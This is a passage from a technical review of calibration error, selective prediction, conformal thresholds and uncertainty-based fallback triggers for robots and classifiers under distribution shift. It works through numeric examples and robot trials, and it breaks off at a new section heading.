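This is a weak test of deep ensembles because all five probes use the same features from one encoder, as in the last-layer methods of the 2019 benchmark. Training a linear probe is also a much simpler problem than training a deep network, so the ensemble members have far less room to reach different solutions. The researchers used a different optimiser for the ensemble members than for the single probe, which could explain some of the improvement. Several separately pretrained encoders might produce more varied predictions, but training them would take far more compute.

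Replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process roughly halved the signed calibration error under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy, but raised ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on every image could produce the same pattern, and raising the temperature would do that with less computation. The study does not compare the Gaussian process with a temperature chosen to give the same ECE on clean images, so we cannot tell whether the Gaussian process responded specifically to cloud.

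The team first tried a distance-based kernel for the Gaussian process, but it gave unstable results for several encoders, so they switched to a linear kernel. With a linear kernel, the model is equivalent to a linear layer with Gaussian weights, and its variance depends on the size and direction of the features. It therefore lacks the distance-based similarity that SNGP uses, so the result provides little evidence about distance-aware methods.

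Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions also improved accuracy only slightly under heavy cloud. Some of this is unavoidable when accuracy is low. If only 15% of predictions are right, withholding 10% that are all wrong raises accuracy to just 16.7%. But confidence had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, according to a measure that covers all possible rejection rates.

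Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite-trained encoders stay confident because their features change too little. They compared each encoder's arrangement of clean images with its arrangement of corrupted ones, where a score of 1 means the arrangement did not change. The average was about 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the others. Encoders whose features changed less also tended to have larger increases in ECE. If a cloudy image produces almost the same features as a clear one, the probe's confidence should barely drop, much as in feature collapse. One encoder, Panopticon, does not fit this explanation well. Its score was 0.79, but it made the fewest highly confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot.

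### Graph networks and the direction of the error

Distribution shift can also make a network underconfident. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) derives when this happens in a simple graph neural network, which classifies linked items, such as users of a social network, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours.

The analysis uses two classes and a linear classifier that averages the neighbours' features. Let $h$ be the share of links that join items of the same class, and $\rho$ a measure of how clearly the features separate the classes. If the network is calibrated on a training graph with share $h_s$, then on a test graph with share $h_t$ a prediction with confidence $\sigma(t)$ is right with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

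$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}.$$

The network is overconfident when $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident when $\kappa$ is above 1. Suppose $\rho = 1$ and 80% of links in the training graph join items of the same class. If this share falls to 70% in the test graph, predictions with 90% confidence are correct about 79% of the time. If the share rises to 90%, they are correct about 97% of the time, because neighbours are more informative than they were in training. Adding noise to the features can make this network overconfident but not underconfident.

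The formula also gives the ideal temperature, $T = 1/\kappa$. One temperature is enough if the shift affects the whole graph equally, but choosing it requires knowing the accuracy on the new data. Bahi tested this on five real graphs after adding artificial noise to their features. With a temperature fitted using the test labels, ECE was between 0.007 and 0.024 on every graph. A method that estimated accuracy without labels was unreliable. On a graph of Amazon products, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true value was 38%, which raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.432.

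The paper argues that temperatures fitted on the original data fail under shift, but they lowered ECE on four of the five graphs, in one case from 0.132 to 0.052, and raised it on the fifth from 0.145 to 0.206. An old temperature can still help if the network remains overconfident after the shift.

### Separating architecture, data and accuracy

These studies compare existing models, so the satellite-trained and photograph-trained encoders differ in architecture, size and training procedure as well as in their training images. Pretraining on photographs often includes random blur and colour changes, whereas pretraining on satellite images relies more on cropping, flipping and hiding parts of the image. The photograph-trained encoders may have lost less calibration under motion blur because they had already been trained on blurred images.

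Differences in accuracy can also look like differences in how well confidence responds to shift. If two networks have a mean confidence of 0.85 in fog, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their signed calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.25. The second network's error is larger because it makes more mistakes, not because its confidence is less sensitive to fog. This may explain part of the advantage of ViT and MLP-Mixer, which were also among the most accurate models. It is less likely to explain the gap between the two groups of satellite-image encoders, whose average accuracy under corruption was similar.

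It is also difficult to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a large pretrained model. A pretraining set of hundreds of millions of images probably contains drawings, cartoons and blurred photographs. Drawings differ from the ImageNet photographs used for fine-tuning, but perhaps not from everything in the pretraining data. Good calibration on drawings could mean that the network's confidence falls appropriately on unfamiliar inputs, or just that it was trained on similar images. Only the first would be reassuring for use in a robot that may meet conditions missing from any training set.

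The BiT experiment on the amount of pretraining data avoids some of these problems by holding the architecture fixed, but it measured calibration only on clean ImageNet images. A more informative experiment would pretrain the same network once with drawings and once without, fine-tune both versions on the same photographs, and compare their confidence and accuracy on drawings.

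## What a calibration score says about a fallback trigger

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions in shifted conditions and hands control to its fallback whenever the network's confidence is below 80%. It hands over 150 decisions and keeps 850, and the network's mean confidence on those 850 is 92%. If the network were calibrated on them, 8%, or 68, would be wrong. If its accuracy on them is only 70%, 255 are wrong, and none of these errors triggers the fallback.

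An 80% threshold makes sense if a wrong action is five times as bad as a handover. If a handover counts as a loss of 1, acting at a confidence of 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as handing over. This holds only if the confidence is calibrated. If the network is right only 55% of the time when its confidence is 0.80, the expected loss from acting is 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, and the robot should have handed over.

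Calibration is only part of the problem, because the robot also has to hand over the right decisions. Suppose half of the 150 would have been wrong. Without a fallback, the network would have made 330 errors, so its overall accuracy is 0.67. The number of remaining errors depends on how the robot chooses the 150:

| Choice of 150 decisions | Errors handed over | Errors the robot still makes |
|---|---|---|
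| At random | about 50 | about 280 |
| Lowest confidence | 75 | 255 |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 150 | 180 |

### Calibration and ranking

A network that assigned a confidence of 0.67 to every decision would have an ECE of zero here, because 67% of its decisions are right. If it had to hand over exactly 150 decisions, it would have to pick them at random, which would leave about 280 errors, more than the badly calibrated network in the example leaves.

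A correction can also improve calibration without reducing the robot's errors at a given handover rate. Suppose engineers correct the overconfidence with a strictly increasing function, which maps 0.92 to 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.55 and leaves the order of the decisions unchanged. If they leave the threshold at 0.80, the robot hands over many more decisions. If they reset it to 0.55 to keep the old handover rate, the robot keeps the same 850 decisions and makes the same 255 errors.

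*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this argument for any correction that preserves the order of the scores. Temperature scaling preserves the order with two classes but can change it slightly with more. For example, a prediction of (0.79, 0.105, 0.105) has higher confidence than one of (0.69, 0.31, 0), but with $T = 2$ their confidences become 0.58 and 0.60, so the order switches. Other corrections, such as histogram binning, create ties. Histogram binning replaces all the confidences in a bin with one value, so a robot that needs to hand over only some of the cases in a bin has to choose them at random.

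In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three network designs, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but hardly improved the choice of which predictions to reject. Ensembles of five networks improved that choice the most, because averaging their outputs can change the order of the scores.

### Measuring how well a score selects errors

In selective prediction, a model may withhold an answer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs the model answers and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs. If each answer is either right or wrong, selective risk is the error rate. The robot in the example has a coverage of 0.85 and a selective risk of 0.30. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk too. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage.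 A lower AURC is better.

A robot uses only one threshold at a time, so an average over all thresholds may hide poor performance at the one in use. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) therefore also measures the highest coverage at a chosen risk. In the example, only 670 decisions are right, so even a perfect ranking could keep at most 744 decisions at 90% accuracy.

AURC also depends on the network's overall accuracy. To separate this from the quality of the ranking, Rabanser and Papernot compare each network with a perfect ranking of its own predictions. If the overall accuracy is $a$ and the coverage is $c$, a perfect ranking achieves a selective accuracy of

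$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

For the robot this is 0.67/0.85 = 0.788, compared with its actual 0.70. The gap of 0.088 corresponds to the 75 errors that a perfect ranking would have avoided. It may be impossible for any score to close this gap, because some outcomes can't be predicted from the input.

Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap grew as they increased the corruption of CIFAR-10 images. But a larger gap does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. If a network rejects half its predictions at random, the gap is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.40 at 60%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses a normalised AURC and finds that the gains from better confidence scores carried over from ImageNet to a newly collected version of its test set. It attributes an apparent lack of robustness to the classifier's lower accuracy.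 Ranking may therefore survive a mild natural shift better than calibration.

The choice of score matters even within one ensemble. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compares three scores on held-out images. AURC (lower is better) was 0.031 for the highest averaged probability, 0.036 for the variance of the predictions and 0.045 for mutual information, which measures disagreement between members. This is probably because many errors occur on ambiguous images, where the members are all similarly unsure. Disagreement may still help to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a trigger based on it alone could miss many errors on familiar ones.

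According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), large comparisons keep finding that simple confidence scores are hard to beat once image classifiers are well trained.

### What an average calibration error can hide

Opposite errors within a bin can cancel when ECE is computed. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence is off by 0.10 in each half. A fallback triggered by confidence below 0.90 would replace the more reliable half. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out this cancellation, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that binned estimates are biased and highly sensitive to the number of bins.

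Comparisons of ECE between groups or models can be less sensitive to binning than the ECE values are. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, calculated ECE for 1,248 patient groups, first with equal-width bins and then with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. The averages were 0.069 and 0.076, and the two methods ranked the groups almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. But the largest difference for a single group was 0.069, as large as the average ECE with equal-width bins.

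Good average calibration can also hide dangerous overconfidence in a subgroup. Suppose a robot reports a confidence of 0.92 on each of 1,000 steps. It is right on 94% of the 950 steps across flat floor and 54% of the 50 steps on stairs. That makes 920 correct steps in total, so its ECE is zero. On the stairs, however, it makes 23 errors instead of the 4 expected from its confidence, and no confidence threshold can separate the stairs from the floor. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in classifiers of medical conditions, where calibration error was substantially higher for patients who had a condition than for those who did not, regardless of the number of bins.

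ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a separate index for each. For a fallback trigger, the most relevant figure is the signed error (confidence minus accuracy) on the decisions the robot keeps, which is 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 in the first example. If the network were underconfident on the other 150, the average signed error over all 1,000 would look better without the robot being any safer.

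Labels cause another problem when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose 60% of demonstrators would pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right. A network that gives left a probability of 0.6 matches this split exactly. If each test case records the choice of one random demonstrator, the network is right 60% of the time and looks calibrated. If each test case records the majority choice, left is always correct, so the same network looks underconfident and a network that gives left a probability of 1 looks perfect.

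*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect using photographs with about 51 human labels each and sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. Fitting a temperature to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the full range of human answers than fitting it to those answers directly. The score was worse for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs. Some of the difference for sentence pairs may come from distribution shift, because the test used especially ambiguous pairs, while the single-label temperature was probably fitted to more ordinary ones.

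An action that differs from the label is also not always a failure. Passing the obstacle on the right is safe even if the recorded demonstrator went left. Some of the robot's 255 errors may therefore be harmless, so tests of a fallback should count collisions or falls as well as actions that differ from the label.

Most of the evidence about graded shift comes from synthetic corruptions, and the average score weights each type equally. A network with an ECE of 0.05 under 15 corruptions and 0.45 under motion blur has an average of 0.075. For a legged robot whose camera shakes with every step, motion blur might be the most common of the 16. A benchmark can also omit the shift that the robot will meet, such as a reflective floor or a partly blocked lens.

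### Whether calibration error is unfair to uncertain models

All these criticisms start from the premise that a good model should have low calibration error. Gopal (2021) disputes this premise in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* for methods that represent uncertainty about the model itself, such as ensembles and Bayesian neural networks.

Suppose a network's accuracy on a new kind of floor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The best single forecast is 0.7. Whichever accuracy is correct, the calibration error on that floor is 0.2, and collecting more data there does not reduce it. The forecast was reasonable, but the errors on one floor share a cause, so they don't average out.

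Gopal's own example uses a model that believes

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta, 1).$$

Averaged over $\theta$, the model predicts that half of the values $y_i$ will be below zero. If the true $\theta$ is 0.5, only 31% will be, so the model looks miscalibrated even though it assigns the true value a fairly high probability density. Conversely, if the data come from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the calibration error is zero even though the model is wrong, since every value of $\theta$ implies a variance of 1.

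As an alternative, Gopal uses posterior predictive checks, which test whether the observed ECE is plausible under the model. For an ensemble, the check picks one member at random and draws an artificial label for every image from that member's probabilities. It then calculates the ECE of the ensemble's averaged predictions against these labels. Repeating this many times gives a range of simulated ECE values, and the ensemble passes if its real ECE falls within that range. For dropout, the check picks a random mask instead of a member.

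Gopal applied the check to the CIFAR-10 ensemble and dropout networks that Ovadia and colleagues had trained, after fitting a separate temperature for each of 50 members or masks on clean test images. With 19 types of corruption, the numbers that passed at each severity were:

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Dropout | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
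| Ensemble, new random member for each image | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The last version, like ordinary calibration tests, treats the images as independent, and it failed far more often. Gopal concludes that rising ECE alone would wrongly suggest that these models do not represent their own limits.

The argument about a single floor is sound, but it has a testable consequence. If 0.7 is a fair average of 0.9 and 0.5, the network should be underconfident on about half of all new floors. Likewise, if uncertainty about the error rate explained the high ECE, the real values should be spread throughout the simulated ranges.

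Under zoom blur, the ensemble's real ECE exceeded 71%, 29% and 55% of the simulated values at the three lowest severities, and 92% and 100% at the two highest. Under impulse noise, it exceeded 92% to 98% of the simulated values at the first four severities, all of which passed, and every simulated value at the fifth. So the argument can account for some calibration error under mild corruption, but under strong corruption, these ensembles were often worse calibrated than their own uncertainty allowed for.

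The check is also easy to pass. Each of the 50 members produces about 2% of the simulations, so one unusual member can stretch the range enough to include the real ECE. For tests on tables of numerical data, Gopal required the real value to fall within the middle 95% of simulations. Under that stricter rule, a value higher than 98% of them would fail.

A model with very wide uncertainty also passes calibration checks more easily. In a simulated problem with a gap in the training data, calibration errors spanned a range of 1.32 for dropout and 0.40 for an ensemble, and both passed. Gopal prefers the narrower range in such cases and acknowledges that an incorrect model can pass every check.

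A robot on the bad floor makes errors half the time, even if its forecast of 0.7 was reasonable, and a threshold of 0.65 would let it continue. The system could instead use the spread behind the forecast and switch to the fallback whenever the chance that its accuracy is below 0.65 exceeds, say, 10%. The robot would then use its fallback on either floor until it had evidence that its policy worked there.

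### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without calibrated uncertainty, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose engineers record the highest uncertainty score in each of 19 successful runs and want the fallback to start in at most 10% of such runs. With $n$ scores and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

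$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. Here this is the 18th of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.42, the fallback starts whenever the uncertainty exceeds 0.42.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among all the runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. This guarantee holds for any network and any continuous score, even a useless one.

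This counting requires the calibration and deployment runs to be exchangeable, and distribution shift breaks that condition. If all 19 calibration runs were on a dry floor and the next run is on a wet one, its score may be more likely to rank near the top. The fallback would then start more often than planned, which might be useful. But if the policy fails more often on the wet floor while its scores stay the same, the rule provides no protection, because it limits only unnecessary handovers.

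Gustafsson and colleagues found that prediction intervals lose coverage under shift. If a robot's position errors are Gaussian with mean zero and their standard deviation doubles, a conformal interval that covered 90% of the errors now covers only 59%.

Related methods aim to limit errors instead of handovers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a rule that chooses the smallest confidence threshold at which the error rate among accepted predictions stays below a set level. This is hard because a stricter threshold can increase the error rate. If there is one mistake among the 20 most confident predictions, the error rate is 5%, but if that mistake is in the top 10, accepting only those 10 raises the error rate to 10%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore accepts a threshold only if it and every stricter one meet the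 target on the calibration data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept a case and another to determine how many possible answers the system returns for it.

*ShiftGuard* describes an earlier method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a binomial confidence interval to bound the error rate. Suppose that on familiar data the robot keeps 850 decisions and 43 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 6.5%. This limit accounts for random variation in which 850 cases were sampled, but not for a change in conditions that raises the error rate to 30%.

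Engineers can watch for signs that exchangeability has failed. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) fits a limit on coverage to familiar data and treats violations over a window of inputs as evidence of shift. If a robot normally hands over about 50 of every 1,000 decisions, 150 would be a strong warning. A normal rate is weaker evidence of safety, because a network can make more errors without becoming less confident.

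### A threshold based on states where the policy did worse

The electricity-grid controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* sets its threshold using cases of poor performance. Its uncertainty score measures how much several networks, each run with several dropout masks, disagree about the future results of an action.

To choose the threshold, the method compares the learned policy with a reference policy on held-out states. It measures how much more the learned policy violates the grid's limits over time and how much reward it loses. It then keeps only the critical states, where one of these gaps is well above the acceptable level, and sets the threshold at a low percentile of their uncertainty scores. With a miss tolerance of 0.10, about 90% of the critical states have scores high enough to start the fallback.

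The conformal example limited how often the fallback starts in successful runs, whereas this rule limits how often the fallback fails to start when the policy does badly. This rule also depends only on ranks, so the raw uncertainty needs no calibration. The method fits a separate threshold for each trained model because the models' uncertainty scales are not comparable.

In simulation, a tolerance of 0.10 started the fallback in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the gap in constraint costs on critical states. With a tolerance of 0.20, the figures were 61.5% and 88.0%. Starting the fallback at random in the same shares of episodes would remove at most about 76% and 62% of the gap on average. Using the score therefore picked out the more harmful cases, but strong protection meant using the fallback in most episodes.

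The same study shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a detector can do this well without indicating how much harm will follow. Four standard detectors, which measured how unusual the policy's internal features were, scored a random unfamiliar episode above a random familiar one 97% to 98% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for the uncertainty score. But among unfamiliar episodes, the uncertainty score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with constraint violations, while the detectors' correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11.

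The threshold still depends on which calibration states are chosen. The critical states came from artificial changes such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power. The 10% miss rate applies to future critical states only if their scores are similar. If a new fault makes the policy fail while the networks agree, the scores could be below the threshold every time that fault occurs. The method also needs a reference policy that performs well on the calibration states, which may be easier to obtain in a grid simulation than for a robot on unfamiliar ground.

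### From separate images to continuous control

A robot's policy can cause its own distribution shift, even in a familiar room, because the robot's actions change its later inputs, unlike a classifier's answers in an image benchmark. If a legged robot misplaces a foot, its body tilts and its camera points in an unusual direction. The next image may then be further from the training data, which makes another error more likely.

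Handing control to the fallback also affects later steps. In the grid, an action that drains the batteries limits the options for the rest of the day, including the fallback's. The grid study partly accounts for this by measuring performance gaps over a long period, but its fallback optimises only the current step. A threshold fitted on runs without a fallback may also perform differently once the fallback is active, because the system then visits other states.

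Errors in control are also correlated in time. Suppose a policy is wrong on 1% of its decisions and makes 500 decisions in a run. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without any is 0.7%. If the decisions instead come in blocks of 50 that are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 90%. Accuracy and calibration can be identical in both cases. Independent errors affect almost every run but may be brief enough for the robot to recover. At 50 decisions a second, a block of errors lasts one second, which could be long enough for the robot to fall.

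Correlation also reduces the evidence in a test. At the same rate, the 1,000 decisions in the first example take 20 seconds, and the 255 errors could all belong to one failure lasting about five seconds. The binomial limit of 6.5% assumed 850 independent decisions, so it would be far too optimistic for consecutive ones. Recording one score per run, as in the conformal example, avoids treating neighbouring moments as independent, but each run then gives only one data point. The guarantee of 10% unnecessary handovers holds on average over possible calibration sets, but with just 19 runs, the true rate would be above about 23% for one set in twenty.

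## Robots that switch controllers when an ensemble or Bayesian network is unsure

Unlike image benchmarks, robot trials can test whether switching to a fallback controller when uncertainty is high reduces failures. Researchers have built such switches for pendulums, cars, walking robots and laboratory arms. Most of the tests were in simulation, and few checked whether the uncertainty score was calibrated.

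### Changes in the robot's own body

Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied robots whose masses and limb lengths change without warning. They call each combination a context. The controller learns from demonstrations in some contexts and is then used in others. It cannot observe mass or length directly, so its input is a short window of recent states, actions and rewards, which can show, for example, that the same push now moves a limb less.

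The controller is a Bayesian neural network trained by the variational method of Blundell and colleagues. At each step it samples several sets of weights, and its uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the resulting actions, smoothed over time. The controller stops when this score exceeds $c\,\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the average uncertainty over the contexts it has already trained on and $c$ is a constant. It then requests demonstrations in the new context, retrains on all the data and starts again. With $\Omega = 0.10$ and $c = 1.5$, the controller requests demonstrations when the score exceeds 0.15. If noisy demonstrations in one context raise $\Omega$ to 0.20, the threshold rises to 0.30, and a new context with a score of 0.25 no longer triggers a request.

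The team tested the score on a physical Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven arm swings a pole upright and balances it. They trained the controller in one context, then attached different weights to the pole and ran the controller five times in each context. Higher total uncertainty over an episode went with lower total reward, so the score was useful for ranking the contexts. The study did not compare the estimated standard deviations with the size of the controller's errors, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

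The pendulum result also does not show that the uncertainty score rises early enough to prevent a failure, because it is a correlation between totals for whole episodes. A pendulum that has started to fail visits states missing from the demonstrations, and these states can themselves raise the score.

Thakur and colleagues tested the fallback only in simulation. In one test, the controller could make two requests for demonstrations, and it earned more reward across all contexts than a controller that used its two requests on the first two contexts it encountered. The researchers had made those two contexts similar and the third different. With the contexts in random order, the method performed almost as well as a learner that requested a demonstration every time, while making fewer requests. Lower values of $c$ led to more requests but little extra reward.

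### Faster cars at an intersection

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) used an ensemble of ten networks to decide when a simulated car should cross an intersection. In training, the car met one to four other vehicles with desired speeds between 8 and 12 m/s. Four times a second, it chose between crossing, giving way and following one of the other vehicles. Each network estimated the total future reward that each option would bring.

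The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In familiar traffic, the score of the chosen option averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2. The car may choose only options below the threshold. If there are none, it gives way and may brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of the usual 5. From 10 m/s, full braking at the higher rate stops the car in 5 metres instead of 10.

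On 100 test episodes with familiar traffic, the threshold prevented all the collisions. In one episode that had ended in a crash without the threshold, uncertainty had risen well before the impact, and with it the car braked in time. In further tests, all the other vehicles drove at a fixed speed, which was varied from 10 to 20 m/s. The threshold prevented most of the collisions, and the car used its fallback in more episodes as the traffic got faster. The study plots collision rates against speed but does not list them.

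This is good evidence that an ensemble's score can rise in time under distribution shift, although this shift was relatively easy to detect. The networks receive the other vehicles' speeds as direct inputs, so an unusually fast vehicle puts an input outside its training range. A network that had to infer speed from camera images might produce similar features for fast and slow vehicles.

The score also depends on the mean of the estimates, not only on how much they differ. If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04, the score is 0.05 when their mean is 0.8 and 0.4 when their mean is 0.1. The fallback can therefore start because the networks all predict a poor outcome, even when their estimates are close together. This may make the car safer, but it prevents the result from isolating the effect of disagreement. The score is not a probability of collision, so the study shows that the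 score is useful for ranking, but not that it is calibrated.

### How fixed random priors keep networks apart

Each of the ten networks had a second, untrained network added to it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced this design because the members of an ordinary ensemble may all generalise in the same way. For example, if a robot has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, and their agreement then looks like certainty.

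With random priors, member $k$ predicts

$$Q_k(x) = f_k(x) + \beta\,p_k(x),$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the prior network, whose random weights never change, and $\beta$ sets the prior's influence. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data, so $f_k$ learns the difference between the right answer and its own prior.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, the correct output for a familiar input is 1, and two priors give 0.5 and −0.3 there. The trainable networks then learn to output 0.5 and 1.3, so both sums equal 1. At an unfamiliar input, the priors might give 2.0 and −1.0. If the trainable outputs stay the same, the two predictions are 2.5 and 0.3. Training on data near that input would make the trainable networks correct for their priors, and the disagreement would disappear.

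For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exact samples from the posterior. Each member draws random prior weights $\tilde\theta$ and noisy copies $\tilde y_i$ of the training targets, and its final weights are

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_i \bigl(\tilde y_i - (\tilde\theta + \theta)^\top x_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right],$$

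where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ the prior variance. In a direction that the training inputs never use, the squared errors do not depend on $\theta$. The penalty then sets $\theta$ to zero in that direction, and the member keeps its own random weight.

A pixel that is black in every training image is one such direction. Ordinary ensemble members all give it no weight, but members with random priors give it different weights. Their predictions therefore differ when the pixel lights up, which could trigger a switch to a fallback controller. The random weights also disturb the prediction, causing some of the damage that Izmailov and colleagues found in Bayesian averages. In a linear model, averaging ten members reduces this disturbance to about a third of its size in one member.

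*Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites theoretical results that this method's uncertainty estimates are conservative. But in deep networks generally, the trainable part could still cancel its prior when it extrapolates. Hoel and colleagues suggest that priors also help with rare events in the training data, because the networks are seldom updated on these events and the priors stay uncorrected. But they compared their ensemble only with a single ordinary network, so their study does not show how much the priors contributed.

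Osband and colleagues also prove that duplicating the whole training set does not change the spread of Monte Carlo dropout. They call the result somewhat contrived, but it means the spread is the same for one observation of a noisy outcome as for a thousand identical ones. A trigger based on dropout may therefore be a poor measure of how much evidence the network has seen.

### Driving faster than in training

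*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested a different score against an ensemble and dropout. The simulated car drives on a four-lane highway with 50 other vehicles. It has a fast policy, rewarded for speed and avoiding collisions, and a safe policy, rewarded only for avoiding collisions. Both policies were trained at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. A separate network, trained on 30,000 runs in the same speed range, predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, on a scale from 0 (very far) to 1 (touching).

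The system adds a safety margin $q_t$ to this prediction and switches to the safe policy when the sum reaches a threshold. The margin adapts while the car drives. When the true closeness turns out to exceed the prediction by more than the margin, the system counts an error, $\text{err}_t = 1$. It then updates the margin by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate and $\eta$ the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an error raises the margin by 0.09, and a correct interval lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one interval in ten is wrong. This is a version of conformal prediction for data that change over time.

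The researchers then let the car drive faster than it ever had in training. They report the mean duration of runs instead of collision rates. Since a run ends only at a collision or after 40 seconds, the mean sets a minimum for the share of runs that crashed, which the last column gives. If the mean is 13.3 seconds, for example, at most a third of the runs lasted the full 40 seconds, so at least two-thirds crashed.

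| Controller | Permitted speed (m/s) | Mean duration (s) | Mean speed (m/s) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 20–30 | 33.6 | 29.0 | at least 16% |
| Fast policy alone | 20–40 | 19.4 | 35.1 | at least 51% |
| Fast policy alone | 20–50 | 13.3 | 36.0 | at least 66% |
| Learned policy that receives the margin | 20–30 | 32.2 | 29.4 | at least 19% |
| Learned policy that receives the margin | 20–40 | 25.0 | 32.1 | at least 37% |
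| Learned policy that receives the margin | 20–50 | 20.1 | 34.0 | at least 49% |
| Switching between policies | 20–30 | 38.7 | 24.2 | at least 3% |
| Switching between policies | 20–40 | 37.8 | 23.9 | at least 5% |
| Switching between policies | 20–50 | 34.9 | 25.3 | at least 12% |

The switching controller lasted much longer in every range, but it also drove much more slowly. A car that always used the safe policy would have gained some of the same benefit, but the table has no numbers for that case. In the 20–40 m/s range, Huang and colleagues varied the threshold to compare methods at the same collision frequency, and their controller drove faster than those using a five-network ensemble or dropout. They plotted this result without giving the numbers, and they did not test the ensemble in the widest range.

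The comparison does not show that the ensemble's score stayed low before crashes. Each of the five networks trained on a separate fifth of the data, which makes the ensemble weaker than if all five had trained on the full dataset. The adaptive margin also uses the true distances observed during the run, which the ensemble's score does not. Such feedback helps where it exists, but a robot can benefit from it only if it survives its early mistakes.

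The third controller in the table learned by trial and error how to use the margin. In the widest range, it did no better than a version that never received the margin and lasted 20.3 seconds. Huang and colleagues suspect that the controller saw only small margins in training and so never learned how to respond to a large one.

The method has a formal guarantee of calibration over time. If closeness ranges from 0 to 1, the share of wrong intervals in any window of $W$ steps is at most $\alpha + (1+\eta)/(\eta W)$. With the values above, the bound is 21% for 100 steps and 11.1% for 1,000. It applies to errors in predicted distance and does not limit how often the robot collides.

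Huang and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose camera-based position tracking can fail when it moves fast. A network predicted these failures, and the fallback was to slow down. They trained the network at one setting of the steering gain, which determines how hard the robot corrects its course, and tested it far beyond that setting. The robot was supposed to finish each route where it started, and over three repetitions of three routes, adding the margin generally reduced the distance between its start and end points. The predictor also raised many false alarms, so they added a rule to override some of them. The physical trial did not include an ensemble or dropout.

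### A chemistry robot with a rule-based backup

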